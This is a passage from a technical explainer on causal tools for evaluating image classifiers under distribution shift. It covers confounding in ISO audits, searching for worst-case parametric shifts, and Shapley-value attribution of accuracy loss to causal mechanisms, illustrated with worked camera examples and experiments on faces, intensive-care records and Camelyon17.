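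In the second row, a poor lens is assumed to lower accuracy by 10 points and, in equal light, to account for 60% of high-ISO photographs and 20% of low-ISO ones. The bias is $10 \times (0.6-0.2) = 4$ points. The same calculation can be used to check a finished estimate. With these shares, a lens that lowered accuracy by 11 points could produce an apparent ISO effect of 4.4 points even if ISO had no effect.

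The data contain no dark photographs at low ISO, so the forest extrapolates the accuracy in the third row from other photographs. A tree that splits first on light would use the dark photographs at higher ISO and predict 70%. A tree that splits first on ISO would use the low-ISO photographs, all of them bright, and predict 92%. The forest gives an estimate even for combinations with no photographs, so an analyst should count the photographs in each combination before trusting its estimate. Automatic exposure makes such gaps likely because it is designed to avoid some combinations of light and settings.

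The subject of the photograph is another possible confounder. In these tests, a program chose the corruptions without regard to what the picture showed, but photographers may use a high ISO more often for concerts and indoor sports. If those subjects are hard to recognise, high ISO will seem more harmful than it is. Adjusting for the kind of scene would help, as long as the camera settings didn't influence what people photographed.

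Drenkow and colleagues tested the audit only on simulated images, but a team with its own cameras could check it on real ones. The team could estimate the effect of ISO from a month of pictures taken on automatic settings, then fix the ISO at a high or low value during randomly chosen hours and compare the two estimates.

### Finding the worst plausible change in conditions

The audit estimates the effect of changing one factor in every photograph. When a model is used in a new setting, several factors usually change at once, and only partly. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search for the combination of limited changes that would most harm a model's performance, using only data from the original setting.

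They describe each change as a soft intervention on one mechanism. For a factor $V$ that is either 0 or 1, with parents $\mathrm{pa}$, the new mechanism is

$$P_\delta(V=1 \mid \mathrm{pa}) = \sigma\big(\eta(\mathrm{pa}) + \delta\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the original log-odds, $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, and $\delta$ is the size of the change. Using a separate $\delta$ for each value of the parents allows more detailed changes. The analyst limits the total size of the changes, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \lambda$, and looks for the changes that produce the highest expected loss.

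In the worked example, overall accuracy is 83.4%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a dark scene raises the share of dark scenes from 40% to 64% and lowers accuracy to 78.3%. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a high ISO in bright scenes raises the share of bright scenes shot at high ISO from 10% to 23%, but lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The worst change of this size would therefore consist almost entirely of an increase in the share of dark scenes.

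With many factors, the search is harder. One option is to reweight the original photographs to imitate each new distribution, but a few photographs can then get enormous weights, and the search can settle on a change whose estimate is bad only by chance. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the expected loss $\ell$ near the original distribution by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

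The vector $g$ and matrix $H$ contain the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the changes, and both can be computed from ordinary averages over the original data. For a single yes-or-no factor without parents, $g$ is the covariance between the factor and the loss. For darkness in the worked example, this is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 20.6 = 4.9$ points. With the second-order term, the approximation predicts a loss of 5.4 points for a change of 1, while the exact loss is 5.0. Standard algorithms can quickly find the worst change within the limit under this approximation, although it becomes less reliable as the changes grow.

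For their image experiment, Thams and colleagues used a generator that draws faces from a causal graph of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify the faces as male or female, then searched for the worst change in 31 log-odds with a total size of at most 2. They repeated the search on 100 validation sets:

| | Quadratic approximation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
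| Predicted accuracy after the worst change found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy after that change | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Average search time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

Accuracy was 91.2% before any change. The quadratic approximation found a more harmful change than reweighting did in 96 of the 100 searches, and its predictions were closer to the actual losses. Reweighting predicted that its change would lower accuracy by 9.1 points, but the actual drop was only 2.3 points.

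One of the harmful changes raised the rate of baldness among older women from 4.7% to 10.9% and made lipstick less common among young women, which suggests that the classifier relied on both attributes. This change did more harm than any of 400 random changes of the same size. With the limit at 8 instead of 2, the average loss was 23 points.

Choosing the limit is hard because the worst change may be absurd. In a medical testing example from Thams and colleagues, a model starts at 75% accuracy. With no limit on changes to testing policy, its accuracy falls to 16% in the worst case, where a hospital tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They suggest showing each result to experts and tightening the limits until the worst case is believable. Limiting how differently testing can change for sick and healthy patients raises the worst case to 50%, and allowing only a moderate change that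 is the same for both raises it to 69%. A camera maker could similarly exclude a camera that raises its ISO in sunlight.

The method applies to recorded factors and how often they occur together. It doesn't directly cover changes in how an image looks when those factors stay the same, such as a shift in colour from a new lens. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case score is misleading if the permitted changes leave out something important in the real world.

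### Attributing a fall in accuracy to particular mechanisms

When a model has already done worse in a new place, its developers want to know which change was responsible. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the fall in performance among the mechanisms of the causal graph. (This is a different group from the Zhang, Zhang and Li who built deep CAMA.)

Suppose the camera from the worked example goes to a darker city, where 60% of scenes are dark. It also gets new exposure software, which uses high ISO for 90% of dark scenes and 60% of bright ones. Accuracy falls from 83.36% to 78.14%. The table shows what it would have been with only one of the changes:

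| Mechanisms from the new setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 83.36% |
| Light only | 79.24% |
| Exposure software only | 81.96% |
| Both | 78.14% |

The darker city costs 4.12 points if it comes first and 3.82 if it comes after the new software. Averaging the two gives 3.97. The same calculation gives 1.25 points for the software, and together they make up the full loss of 5.22. This average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For a set $C$ of mechanisms, the share of mechanism $d$ is

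$$\mathrm{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{d\}} \binom{|C|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\mathrm{Perf}(S \cup \{d\}) - \mathrm{Perf}(S)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{Perf}(S)$ is the performance when only the mechanisms in $S$ have changed. The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism that stayed the same gets zero, and one that improved performance gets a share with the opposite sign.

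Photographs with only the light changed are unavailable, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the original ones. For each mechanism that changes, a photograph's weight is the new probability of the mechanism's value in that photograph divided by the old probability. In the example, each dark photograph counts $0.6/0.4=1.5$ times and each bright one $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ times. If several mechanisms change, the photograph's total weight is the product of its weights for each mechanism.

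For factors with many possible values, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two settings apart and calculate the weights from its probabilities. If the variable has no parents and the two collections are the same size, a value that the classifier assigns to the new setting with 75% probability gets a weight of 3.

The method needs labelled data from both settings, a correct graph and a record of every variable in the graph. Every value in the new setting must also have been possible in the old one. The direction of the arrow between image and label also matters. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model loses the same amount of performance whether $X$ causes $Y$ and $P(X)$ changed, or $Y$ causes $X$ and $P(Y)$ changed. In a simulation where only $P(Y \mid X)$ changed, the method attributed the whole loss to that mechanism when it used the correct graph. When the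 arrow was reversed, it divided the loss between $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$.

A test on intensive-care records shows how developers might use the result. Zhang and colleagues removed some older patients from the records of hospitals in the American Midwest, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the patients' ages. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining with the 250 available Southern records. This problem was easier than most because the researchers had created much of the age difference themselves.

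Their experiment with real images used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, where the task is to find tumours. Pathologists labelled the slides by looking at them, so the graph was $X \to Y$. A ResNet-18 turned each image into features, and the researchers trained a linear classifier for each hospital and tested it on images from the other four. The method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in $P(X)$, the distribution of images, and little to changes in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between images and labels. Zhang and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier studies, in which adapting models to a new hospital's unlabelled images had helped.

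The estimate can't be checked against a true answer, and the overlap requirement may be hard to meet. If staining makes the hospitals' slides easy to tell apart, few slides from one hospital resemble those from another, and those few get most of the weight. The two-variable graph also treats everything about the image as one mechanism, so it can't separate the effects of a new scanner, a different stain and a different mix of patients, which would need different remedies. To separate them, the hospitals would have to record the scanner, the stain and the patients' characteristics, and the graph would need a variable for each.
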